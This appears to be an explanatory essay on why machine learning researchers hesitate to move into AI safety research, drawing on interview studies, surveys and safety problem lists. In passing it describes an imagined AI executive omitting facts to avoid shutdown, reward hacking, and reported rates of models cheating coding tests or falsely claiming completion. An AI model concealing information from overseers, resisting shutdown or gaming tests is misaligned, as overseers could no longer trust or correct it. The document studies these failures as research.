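# Why machine learning researchers hesitate to move into AI safety research, and whether the barriers have fallen

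## What does moving from capabilities to safety research involve?

Machine learning programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. The field produced the chatbots, image generators and coding agents of the 2020s, and most people in it work on making such systems more capable. A much smaller group works on keeping the systems from doing harm. Some researchers take the dangers of advanced AI seriously but don't join that group. The reasons they give, in interviews with 97 AI researchers and elsewhere, include practical ones. They say that safety work lacks clearly defined problems, that its papers earn little credit, that funding and jobs are scarce, and that people who move lose standing, meaning the reputation among peers that affects hiring, promotion, grants and the ability to attract students. The size of these barriers depends on what a researcher would be leaving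 and how far they would move.

### Capabilities, safety and alignment

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems do more, or do the same things better or more cheaply. One example is the residual connection, a shortcut in a neural network that lets a signal skip some layers. It allowed researchers to train much deeper networks than before. Its inventors developed it on image classification, and it later helped with text and speech as well.

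Safety research is technical work whose main aim is to prevent harm from AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes it as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes policy research. It divides the field into assessing risks, building safer systems, monitoring and intervening once a system is in use, and preparing society for failures. One priority concerns models whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers try to remove weapons-related knowledge from such a model so thoroughly that a user cannot easily train it back in. When this works, the model can do less than before, so the work is unlikely to be mistaken for capabilities research.

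Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A typical problem is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what the designers wanted. Alignment researchers look for ways systems can do this and for training methods that prevent it.

Not everyone uses the word "alignment" this way. Casper and colleagues warn that published definitions are not equivalent, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals called alignment. The first is that a system reliably does the tasks people give it. The second is that it doesn't create or worsen bad social trends where people use it. The third concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals and escape human control, the worry that the phrase "AI alignment" was first used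 for, around 2016. These ideals can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome a method that stops a chatbot making up facts, while someone worried about a takeover may object that the method makes the system more competent without adding protection.

So on the task-reliability meaning, a good many researchers who build better chatbots already do alignment, and have nowhere to move to.

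This matters most in training on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by OpenAI's alignment team. The team started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that continued text but often ignored what the user had asked for. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

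The result was both safer and more useful. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. On tasks that required answering only from a supplied text, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% less toxic output when asked to be respectful, though they showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. But the trained models also followed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, they were more toxic than GPT-3 models of the same size, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method makes misuse easier.

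This work is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. The team's stated aim was alignment, but the same training is now an ordinary part of making a product. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, presents it as a standard step in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. A company that didn't care about safety would still want it. One contributor to *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if "capabilities" covers anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or company, alignment is by definition part of capabilities, though only a very small part.

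In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle such questions by measurement. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, extracted the single component that explained about 70% of the differences between models, and used it to give each model a capabilities score. They then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their rankings on that score. For two common tests of alignment with human preferences, the correlations were 78.7% and 62.1%. Capabilities tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this standard the alignment tests hardly measured anything separate from capabilities. Ren and colleagues therefore define safety research as a set of goals that can be empirically separated from general capabilities.

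That correlation is a useful warning about benchmarks but a poor way to sort researchers. It was measured across finished models of very different sizes, so it shows that more capable models tend to please users more, but not what any particular project added. Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT models improved sharply on human preference with no increase in size.

Sorting research by its aim also has a weakness. In *Defining alignment research*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a contributor objects that a definition based on having the right motives favours the in-group, and that science does better to judge the work itself. The objection is fair against motives but weaker against a project's aim, which an outsider can usually infer from what would count as success for the project. Work on human feedback is borderline either way. Including it makes a count of safety researchers larger,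 partly because work that would have gone ahead anyway under another name is relabelled as safety research.

### The rewards of a machine learning career

A machine learning career depends mainly on publishing papers at three conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Specialist conferences in computer vision or language matter within their own subfields. Journals matter much less than in most sciences, and researchers usually post a paper online before conference reviewers have judged it.

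Whether a paper is accepted depends a good deal on luck. In 2014 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted. This affects doctoral students most. Even at a leading American university, a typical student leads only about two papers at the top conferences in five or six years, so one project that reviewers fail to appreciate can halve the publication record the student has when looking for a job.

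A small fraction of papers receives most of the citations. Well-cited researchers attract better students, more invitations and more money, which lead to further citations. Researchers who change fields keep their old citations but lose some of this advantage, because students and collaborators come for the topic as well as the person.

University research depends on grants, which usually specify the subject. A graduate student in the United States costs roughly $100,000 a year, so a computer science grant of half a million dollars pays for about five student-years. Professors have much less computing power than the big AI companies, but a tenured professor can change subject without asking anyone's permission, provided that somebody will fund the students.

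Companies offer nearly the reverse. Pay is much higher and often includes shares that employees receive only if they stay for several years. Researchers have far more compute and can work on the strongest models. They tend to publish less, and promotion depends more on their contributions to the company's systems than on their papers. But the employer decides most of the research agenda, so a researcher who wants to work on safety may need to move to another team or another employer.

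### Four kinds of move

"Moving into safety" can mean at least four things, and people arguing about the barriers often have different ones in mind.

The least disruptive way to move into safety research is to add a single project to existing work. A professor who studies how image classifiers fail might let one student test whether a language model's safeguards fail in similar ways. The lab keeps its grants, its other students and its reputation. If the project goes badly, the student bears most of the loss.

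Changing a research agenda means that most of a researcher's new papers are on a new subject, even if the researcher keeps the same job. The researcher has to learn the subject's literature and which problems its researchers consider worthwhile. Current students may have skills that no longer fit, and the next grant application goes to reviewers who have never heard of the applicant. Academics who talk about losing standing usually mean this kind of move.

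Changing employers brings different losses: salary, unvested shares, access to compute and perhaps a visa. It need not change a researcher's agenda. An expert in finding weaknesses in models can leave a product team for a safety institute and do much the same work there. Some of these moves raise pay, and a researcher who transfers to the safety team at the same company may lose almost nothing.

Finally, a person can enter safety at the start of a career. A new doctoral student has no research agenda to abandon and must spend the first years learning in any case. The student worries instead about whether there will be enough supervisors, jobs and respected venues later. New entrants can make the field grow quickly even if no established researchers move into it. Such growth would show that newcomers can enter the field, but it would not explain why established researchers hesitate.

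### A simple model of the decision

A little arithmetic helps to keep these costs apart. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher has T working years ahead and produces value worth c a year in the present field. In safety the same researcher would produce s a year, but would first lose d years to retraining and would take a one-off loss K, for example in reputation or forfeited shares. Staying yields cT. Moving yields s(T − d) − K. Moving therefore pays if

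s(T − d) − cT > K.

If T = 10, d = 1 and K = 2c (a one-off loss of two years of present output), the condition becomes 9s > 12c, so a year of safety work must be worth more than 1.33 times a year of present work. With only five years ahead, the condition becomes 4s > 7c and the threshold rises to 1.75, because the researcher has fewer years to make up the same losses.

T counts only useful working years, which may end before retirement. A thirty-year-old who expects AI systems to take over most research within five years faces the same calculation as a professor five years from retiring. Expecting fast progress may make safety work seem more valuable, which raises s, but it also leaves less time for the benefits of a move to outweigh its losses.

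Each reported barrier acts mainly on one term:

| Reported barrier | Term | Effect, starting from T = 10, d = 1, K = 2c |
|---|---|---|
| No clear problems | s, sometimes d | If half of all safety years come to nothing, a successful year must be worth 2.67c |
| Papers do not reach respected venues | s | The same work brings less career reward every year |
| Little funding, few jobs | s | Lower pay or fewer students every year; with no post at all, s falls to zero |
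| Time needed to retrain | d | A second lost year raises the threshold from 1.33c to 1.5c |
| Loss of standing | K | Doubling the loss to 4c raises the threshold to 1.56c |

K and s are not perfectly separate, because permanent damage to a researcher's reputation would also lower s each year. The size of K is an open question, though studies of scientists who changed field offer some measurements. The model also assumes that nobody moves back, which overstates the risk for a researcher whose old employer would gladly rehire them.

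The kinds of move now look very different from one another. A professor who gives a fifth of one year to a safety project loses only about 0.2c even if the project produces nothing. For a new student who would need the same training in either field, d applies equally to both and K is close to zero, so safety is the better choice as soon as s exceeds c. The thresholds of 1.33 and 1.75 apply to established researchers who change their whole agenda, or who give up a lot to change employer.

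The answer depends on what "value" means. If it means pay, papers and reputation, s may well be lower than c, and the barriers easily explain hesitation. If it means the good the work does for the world, a researcher who thinks the danger is grave might put s at three times c. With ten years ahead and one year of retraining, the left side of the condition is then 17c, so staying would be the better choice only if the one-off loss exceeded seventeen years of present output, which is more than any plausible loss of standing. A researcher who sees the danger this way and still does not move probably gives great weight to personal rewards, has no post to go to, or doubts that a year of safety work would achieve much.

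## What did machine learning researchers say when asked to consider alignment work?

In February and March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, presented two arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked many of them whether they would work on alignment. Only three said they already did. Most of the others had no stake in the safety field, so their answers are a useful check on the reasons safety researchers give for other people's reluctance.

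### Who took part

Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations, according to *Interviews*, the project's web page. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes those five as generally more senior people whose opinions on safety seemed particularly worth hearing. Everyone was paid for a video call of 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation did not mention AI safety, which made it less likely that only people who already cared about it would reply. Gates recalled a response rate usually below 5%, and thought it had biased the sample towards sociable people with time to spare.

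Most of the interviewees were young academics. Universities employed 73 of them, seven of whom also worked in industry. Thirty-eight were doctoral students and only 15 were professors, ten of them assistant professors. The median age was about 30, and the median h-index was 8, which means eight papers with at least eight citations each. So the interviews included few of the people who would lose the most by changing their research agenda.

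Gates first asked interviewees when, if ever, AI systems would be able to replace all current human jobs, a stage the interviews loosely called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gates then asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The first argument was that a highly intelligent system would be dangerous because it would not do exactly what its designers intended, since nobody yet knows how to turn everything people want into a formula that a system can optimise.

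The second argument was about what researchers call instrumental incentives. The AI chief executive has to send its human overseers a one-page memo before any big plan. It notices that some facts lead them to shut it down, so it leaves those facts out. Staying switched on helps it make a profit, as it would help with almost any other goal, so it avoids being shut down even though nobody has given it a wish to survive.

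In *analyze transcripts*, a quantitative analysis of the transcripts, Maheen Shermohammed and Gates counted 73 people who said at some point that AGI would happen. For each of the two arguments, 55 people said at some point that it was valid. This way of counting is generous, since of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 58 also called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. "Valid" here means that a person granted the argument during a conversation, which is much weaker than being worried about it.

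### Thirteen interested, 35 not

Shermohammed and Gates have answers from 55 people on whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, but all had reservations, and their group was labelled "Interested in long-term safety but". Three already did such work. Another 35 were counted as saying no, including some who had said yes but meant research on the safety of present systems, such as their robustness or privacy. The other four gave answers that fitted none of these categories.

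Almost all of the 13 said they would have to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. In the simple model above, time spent learning counts towards d, while a good question and better incentives raise s. Of these, a list of suitable questions is the easiest for outsiders to provide, and research agendas such as the Singapore Consensus have since tried to provide one.

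Many of the people who weren't interested in alignment work felt the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other priorities, interests and skills, or held a position meant for something else. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. Others thought they were too far from the forefront of the relevant research to be a good fit.

One computational neuroscientist accepted most of the case for alignment work but still declined to do it. This interviewee thought that the failures of present systems would be far worse in a general one, and that people who understood the algorithms had some duty to confront such problems. But computational neuroscience did not seem to be contributing to the danger, and the researcher wanted stronger evidence that the danger was near. The researcher had other things to do, and alignment was "something to get to eventually". None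 of these reasons concerned pay, journals or colleagues' opinions.

The published percentages make it possible to work out how people's answers on alignment work varied with their view of the first argument:

| View of the first argument | Interested | Already in alignment | No | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point (55 people) | 9 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Never called it valid (40 people) | 4 | 0 | 9 | 27 |
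| Gave no view (2 people) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Among researchers with a usable answer, 24% of those who had called the argument valid were interested in alignment work, compared with 31% of those who never had. The second group had only 13 people, so the difference means little. More importantly, 25 of the 37 people in the first group said no. Persuading researchers that misaligned AI would be dangerous mostly did not make them want to work on it.

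Some of those 25 may not have thought the matter urgent. Of the 73 people who expected AGI at some point, 40% gave a date 50 to 200 years away and 18% gave a later one, though some gave more than one estimate. Gates (2022), *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, found that people who expected AGI later tended to be less interested, and all 13 of the interested people had said that AGI would happen. A researcher who expects AGI in 150 years can accept both arguments and still reasonably leave the work to a later generation.

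Gates asked about alignment, not safety research in general. In the interviews, 17 people said they considered misuse of AI a bigger problem than systems with the wrong goals. Someone with that view could turn down alignment work and still be glad to work on removing weapons-related knowledge from a model, for example. So although 35 people refused alignment work, probably fewer would have refused every kind of safety research.

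The choice of whom to ask, however, tends to overstate interest. Gates tended not to ask people who believed that AGI would never come or who had rejected the arguments, because the question would only have frustrated them. As a result, 27 of the 40 people who never called the first argument valid have no usable answer, compared with 18 of the 55 who did. The 13 interested people make up 24% of those with any answer, but the share would fall to 13% of the whole sample if everyone without an answer would have refused. The true share is probably between these figures, since Gates also asked the question less often in the earlier interviews, whatever the interviewee believed.

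Gates also worded the question differently from one interview to the next, asking some people what would motivate them to work on these problems and others what would have to be in place for them or their colleagues to do so. One person, who had not conducted the interviews, did most of the labelling. The labelling was not blind, and Gates did not systematically check it. With so few people, moving three from one category to another would change the interested share by more than five percentage points.

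### What they had done six months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask for permission to publish their transcripts. The other 11 had agreed to publication before they were interviewed. The email also asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs, and whether it had caused the person to take any new action at work. Eighty-two people replied, a far higher response rate than the first invitation had received. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

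None of the 12 people who reported a new action had told Gates they were interested in alignment work. Eleven of the 13 interested people replied to the email, and all 11 said they had done nothing new. Of the people who had said no, 28 replied, and seven of them (25%) reported a new action. The other five people who reported one had given no usable answer to the original question.

This odd result could be due to chance. If stated interest made no difference to what people do, the probability that none of the seven new actions would come from the 11 interested people, out of 39 in the two groups, would be about 8%. Comparing the interested people with all 71 of the others who replied raises the probability to about 15%. So the follow-up can't show that interested people are less likely to act than others.

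The result does suggest that few interested researchers act soon. If a quarter of them normally took some new step within six months, there would be only about a 4% chance that nobody in a group of 11 did, so the true rate is probably lower. About a quarter of the people with an answer had expressed interest. Multiplying the two rates gives perhaps six in every hundred who would express interest and then act on it, and even that is likely too high. The bar for acting was also low, since a new step did not have to mean starting a project, let alone changing fields.

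Gates was not convinced that anyone in the interested group would act, and came to doubt that the question had measured sympathy for the arguments at all. Gates suspected that many people had understood it more narrowly, as asking whether they had enough freedom in their research to take on an alignment project close to their existing work. Their answers would then depend on how much freedom they had and on what they thought alignment meant, which for some was ethics. If so, people who said they were interested were considering adding a single project, the smallest of the four kinds of move, rather than changing their whole research agenda.

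It is easy to express some interest to a friendly interviewer who is paying for your time. But the interested people may have been sincere and still waiting for what they had said they needed, since an hour's conversation did not provide a well-defined research question or the money to pursue it. Gates also suggested that people who declined could have acted without changing their own research, for example by getting a colleague involved.

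Another interview question better predicted effects on belief. Gates asked 58 people whether the conversation had changed their minds, and 24 said yes. Those people were much more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation with new actions was only 0.15. Neither when people expected AGI nor whether they had accepted the arguments helped predict either effect.

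Anyone who wants to estimate how many researchers would move into safety should therefore give little weight to how many say they might.

### Did they fear for their reputations?

The published summary of 55 people's answers does not include fear of losing standing among the reasons for declining. If that fear were the main thing keeping researchers out, the summary would probably at least mention it.

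But the absence is weak evidence. None of the sample questions that Shermohammed and Gates published mentions reputation, so interviewees had to raise it themselves, with a stranger from the alignment community. Researchers who think alignment is somebody else's job have no reason to consider how colleagues would react if they moved into it. Doctoral students, the largest group in the sample, also have little standing to lose, although they have to worry about what future employers will value. Interested people named "incentives" as one of their conditions, and that could easily include professional credit. In a comment under the *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates said that one essay's account of incentives in machine learning resembled things interviewees sometimes said. So career pressures did come up, but it isn't clear how often, or whether they included reputation.

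Gates also asked some interviewees what attitudes they would like their colleagues to have. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wanted their colleagues to care more about ethics or safety. A researcher who thinks colleagues care too little might expect safety work to earn little credit from them, even if many of them privately share that view.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, talked openly about status in an interview he later let Gates publish with his name attached (*Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates, 2022). He guessed that status was probably the strongest of his own motives. He also thought some people stayed out of safety research "because it's so obscure right now". He expected the field to become prestigious in time and dreaded that, because he thought fields do their best work just before it happens.

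Duvenaud was not a typical interviewee, since he already spent time with safety researchers and had put several hundred hours into the subject. Doubts about whether it was worth publishing had held back his own safety work. He and his collaborators would identify a problem and demonstrate it in a toy setting, and by then the point would seem too obvious for a paper. One such point was that a system trying to learn people's preferences from their behaviour may mistake their blunders for things they wanted. They gave up on several of these papers halfway. Other people usually went on to write them, and Duvenaud came to see the papers as valuable and to regret having stopped.

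Duvenaud was talking about how little credit researchers get for work in an obscure field, and he barely addressed whether they would lose the standing they already have. Some academics do actively distrust the safety community. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what one feels towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

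### What larger surveys ask

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but they have mostly asked for opinions about AI risk rather than what respondents themselves would do. AI Impacts, a research project, has run the largest surveys, covering thousands of authors from machine learning conferences. About 40% of its respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

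The 2022 edition of the AI Impacts survey also asked whether society should invest more in AI safety research. Gates, citing someone else's analysis of the data, reports that people early in their careers were more concerned about AI risk than their seniors, and people in industry more than academics. Among Gates's own 97 interviewees, age and employer made little difference to sympathy for the arguments, although academics were somewhat more interested in doing alignment work. A researcher can easily agree that society should invest much more in safety and still expect other people to do the work.

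Severin Field based his survey on 42 of Gates's interview transcripts. He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extract the main objections to worrying about AI, then rewrote nine of them as statements for people to agree or disagree with. He emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students, and 111 responded (10%). Of the respondents, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom Field had reached through a safety fellowship in Cambridge.

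Of these respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The safety researchers in the sample can't explain that majority, because academics agreed at least as strongly as the whole group did (an average of 3.95 against 3.92 on a five-point scale). Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. About half wanted AGI to come "eventually, but not soon", or never. The responses don't show widespread contempt for safety work, though researchers who despise the subject may well have ignored the email.

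Of the same respondents, 43% said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least a fifth of the respondents must have said both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, because a person can believe that somebody ought to be thinking about a remote danger and still find the public discussion of it overheated. But a person who holds both views is not a strong candidate for a career change into alignment work.

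Field also asked how well people knew particular ideas from safety research. Among academics, 70% knew at least a little about the alignment problem, while only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. The two samples aren't properly comparable, and Field's respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject, but a gap that wide does suggest that awareness grew in the years between. Knowledge beyond the basic term was still limited, as 70% of academics had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Gates's second argument, or knew only the phrase.

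The respondents who knew least about these ideas were the least worried, and Field concludes that better communication should begin by explaining the concepts. But the causation could equally run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Even if explanation makes researchers more concerned, the interviews give little reason to expect many of them to move into safety research. Gates explained both arguments in person, at length, to people free to ask questions, and most of those who accepted the first still preferred to continue their current work. Field's nine statements cannot show why, because none mentions funding, publication or the respondent's own career.

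## Did alignment lack clear problems, and does it still?

Some of the researchers who told Gates they might work on alignment said they would first need a more specific research question. Two published lists of safety problems existed by then, one more than five years old. Either the interviewees had not read the lists, or the lists did not contain the kind of question they meant. Machine learning researchers want a problem to have a defined task, a score that shows how well a method performs, and experiments quick enough to repeat many times.

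### Why machine learning runs on scores

Most machine learning research proceeds by trial and error. Theory gives little guidance about which changes will improve a neural network, and researchers often can't explain why a change worked. They therefore need a fast and trustworthy way to tell whether it did. A metric, meaning a score that everyone calculates in the same way, lets different groups compare their methods. It also reveals small gains, so improvements by many people add up. Human judges are a poor substitute because they are slow and expensive, they often disagree, and university researchers usually need an ethics board's approval to use them.

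ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the best-known example. People competed on it because methods that did well on ImageNet usually did well on other vision tasks, and some, like residual connections, also worked well far beyond vision. Few competitors cared much about recognising the objects in the photographs.

Datasets also tend to outlast methods, so building a good benchmark is less risky than developing a new technique. Deep learning made most earlier computer vision techniques obsolete, and a researcher may reasonably fear that the next generation of models will do the same to this year's safety techniques.

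Alignment theory offered almost nothing of this kind. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues complained in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that most earlier alignment work fell into one of two groups. Some researchers studied how to supervise systems smarter than people, but only through theory and toy problems. Others ran experiments on people supervising current models, where that problem hardly arises.

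The theoretical work could be hard to build a career on. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to get a system that knows more than its overseers to report what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions. The system might instead learn to predict what a human would say and report that. A proposed solution fails if anyone can think of a case where it doesn't work. There is no dataset to test it on and no partial score, so a doctoral student who spends a year on the problem may have little to show a conference reviewer.

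Theorists can reply that the hard part of alignment has no metric, so researchers who choose a problem because it has one are working on a different problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set out this reasoning in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, though they work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and write mainly about handing alignment research over to AI. Researchers can measure a model's capability directly, but they can't safely give a very powerful system the opportunity to turn on its operators and watch what it does. They have to study proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about a very powerful system.

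Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, and "fuzzy" if they can't. Judging what a proxy implies is a fuzzy task. Other sciences have fuzzy tasks too, but experiments eventually correct their mistakes, as they corrected nineteenth-century physicists' belief in an ether that carried light. In alignment, a company that trusts a mistaken safety assessment might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

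This is a good reason to doubt that benchmarks can settle whether a future system is safe, but a weaker reason to prefer theory. In the 1980s many able researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics, and their work did not solve it. A problem that is hard to measure may be just as hard to reason about. Even if the theorists are right about what matters most, they concede the researchers' complaint when they say that progress on the central problem cannot be scored.

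### Three lists of problems

The first well-known attempt to supply problems came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, avoided superintelligent machines on purpose, because they thought that talking about them led to vague speculation. They wrote instead about an imaginary robot that cleans offices, and described five things its designers would need to get right:

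- **Side effects.** The robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it should not switch off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, although it can rarely ask the owners.
- **Safe exploration.** It can experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
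- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office should not cause accidents in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues described these problems as ready for experiments, but the problems still lacked metrics, as the paper's discussion of side effects shows. An obvious approach is to penalise a robot for any change to the room since it began work, but then it would also try to stop other people from changing anything. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That fails when doing nothing is drastic, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box. They could also penalise the robot for having too much control over its surroundings, but one standard measure counts only how many different outcomes the robot can choose between, so a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as giving it very little control.

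The systems of 2016 were also too simple to show most of these failures. Amodei and colleagues suggested that this might be why so few people had studied them. They thought a robot was likely to have harmful side effects only in a complicated environment, and might need to be quite sophisticated to cheat dangerously. To run experiments, researchers had to build miniature worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one from a set called AI Safety Gridworlds, in which an agent has to reach a location without doing anything irreversible on the way. Gridworlds produced scores, but it was much less clear than with ImageNet that a good score predicted anything about a real system.

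*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer list of problems, in four areas. Robustness means coping with unusual events and deliberate attacks. For example, a self-driving car should disregard a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Monitoring means noticing hazards, such as a hidden flaw that makes a face-recognition system admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The other two areas are alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety means reducing hazards in how people use AI systems.

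Much of this was already ordinary machine learning. Researchers had worked for years on robustness and anomaly detection. Calibration, which is listed under monitoring, already had a numerical measure. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. A specialist in one of these subjects could work on a problem from the list with almost no retraining, so d in the earlier model was close to zero. Some of the people who took up such problems were therefore probably relabelling work they would have done anyway.

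The alignment part of the list was thinner. In 2022 Hendrycks revisited many of the same areas for readers worried about human extinction, a subject the 2021 paper had played down because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive. Each problem got one to three dots for importance, neglect by others, and tractability, meaning how much progress additional effort was likely to produce. Alignment had four concrete directions: honesty, avoiding excessive power, moral decision-making, and getting AI to do moral philosophy. Only a handful of people were working on avoiding excessive power, and nobody was working on automated moral philosophy, which also got only one dot for tractability. Many other alignment problems had "yet to be concretized".

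The admission is more credible because Hendrycks was trying to attract researchers to these problems and so had good reason to present them as ready. The complaint that alignment lacked clear problems was largely fair in 2022, although safety research as a whole had plenty of clear ones.

### What language models changed

Language models gave researchers real systems that failed in many of the ways these lists had described. Chatbots agreed with users who were wrong, made up sources, and followed harmful requests that were disguised. Anyone could produce these failures by typing a prompt, and could download smaller models to test which kinds of training made the failures rarer.

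Reward hacking shows the difference best. In 2016 the example was an imaginary robot that covers its own eyes. Ten years later, Bowkis and colleagues could quote figures from AI companies' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. A researcher who lowers these rates has a result that others can check.

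Benchmarks followed quickly. Few people were working on deception or power-seeking in 2022, but both now have public tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Alignment no longer lacks defined tasks for the failures that people already know about.

The theorists' central problem seems harder to measure because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. The most influential attempt to measure it used an analogy.

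### How a question about future systems became a number

People can train today's chatbots by rating their answers, because they can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. That may stop working with a system that writes a million lines of code nobody fully understands. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a small language model in place of the person and a large one in place of the future system, to test whether a weaker supervisor could train a stronger model.

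They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and recorded its score. It then labelled new examples, making plenty of mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

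If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers gets 1.

It isn't obvious that the PGR should ever be above 0, because the student is trained to imitate the weak model, mistakes included. Researchers hope that a large model has already learned to do the task from its earlier training on huge amounts of text, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, have since proved that this can happen in a simple two-layer network.

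The design was attractive to machine learning researchers because anyone could try it with any pair of models on almost any task. It required no human participants, so feedback was fast, and a better training method would produce a higher score.

Burns and colleagues found that students almost always beat their supervisors. By how much depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
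|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 with some closer in size | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Further training on the same kind of text, without labels |

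With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the reward for confidence raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But no method worked well on every task. Results were worst on predicting people's preferences, which is the task companies use to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless someone improves it.

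Later researchers found weaknesses in both the method and the number. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the PGR fell steadily on an image task as the gap between supervisor and student widened. This is discouraging because the gap between people and a superhuman system could be very wide. But larger students had recovered more of the gap on Burns and colleagues' language tasks, so the trend seems to depend on the task.

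The PGR is also unstable when the weak model's score is close to the ceiling. With a weak score of 60 and a ceiling of 80, one extra point for the student adds 0.05. If the ceiling is only 62, the same point adds 0.5, so ordinary noise looks like a large gain. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that the PGR becomes meaningless if the weak model beats the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), which studied mathematical problems, found that differences in PGR between weak models gave no meaningful insight.

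The PGR can be respectable even when the weak supervisor was unnecessary. Researchers often have a few correct answers and could simply train the strong model on those. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, the error of a strong model trained that way divided by the error of the weak-to-strong student. Suppose that in the example above, direct training would have reached a score of 75. Using plain error rates, the ratio is 25/30, or 0.83, while the PGR is still 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that using the weak supervisor gave a worse result than training on the few correct answers.

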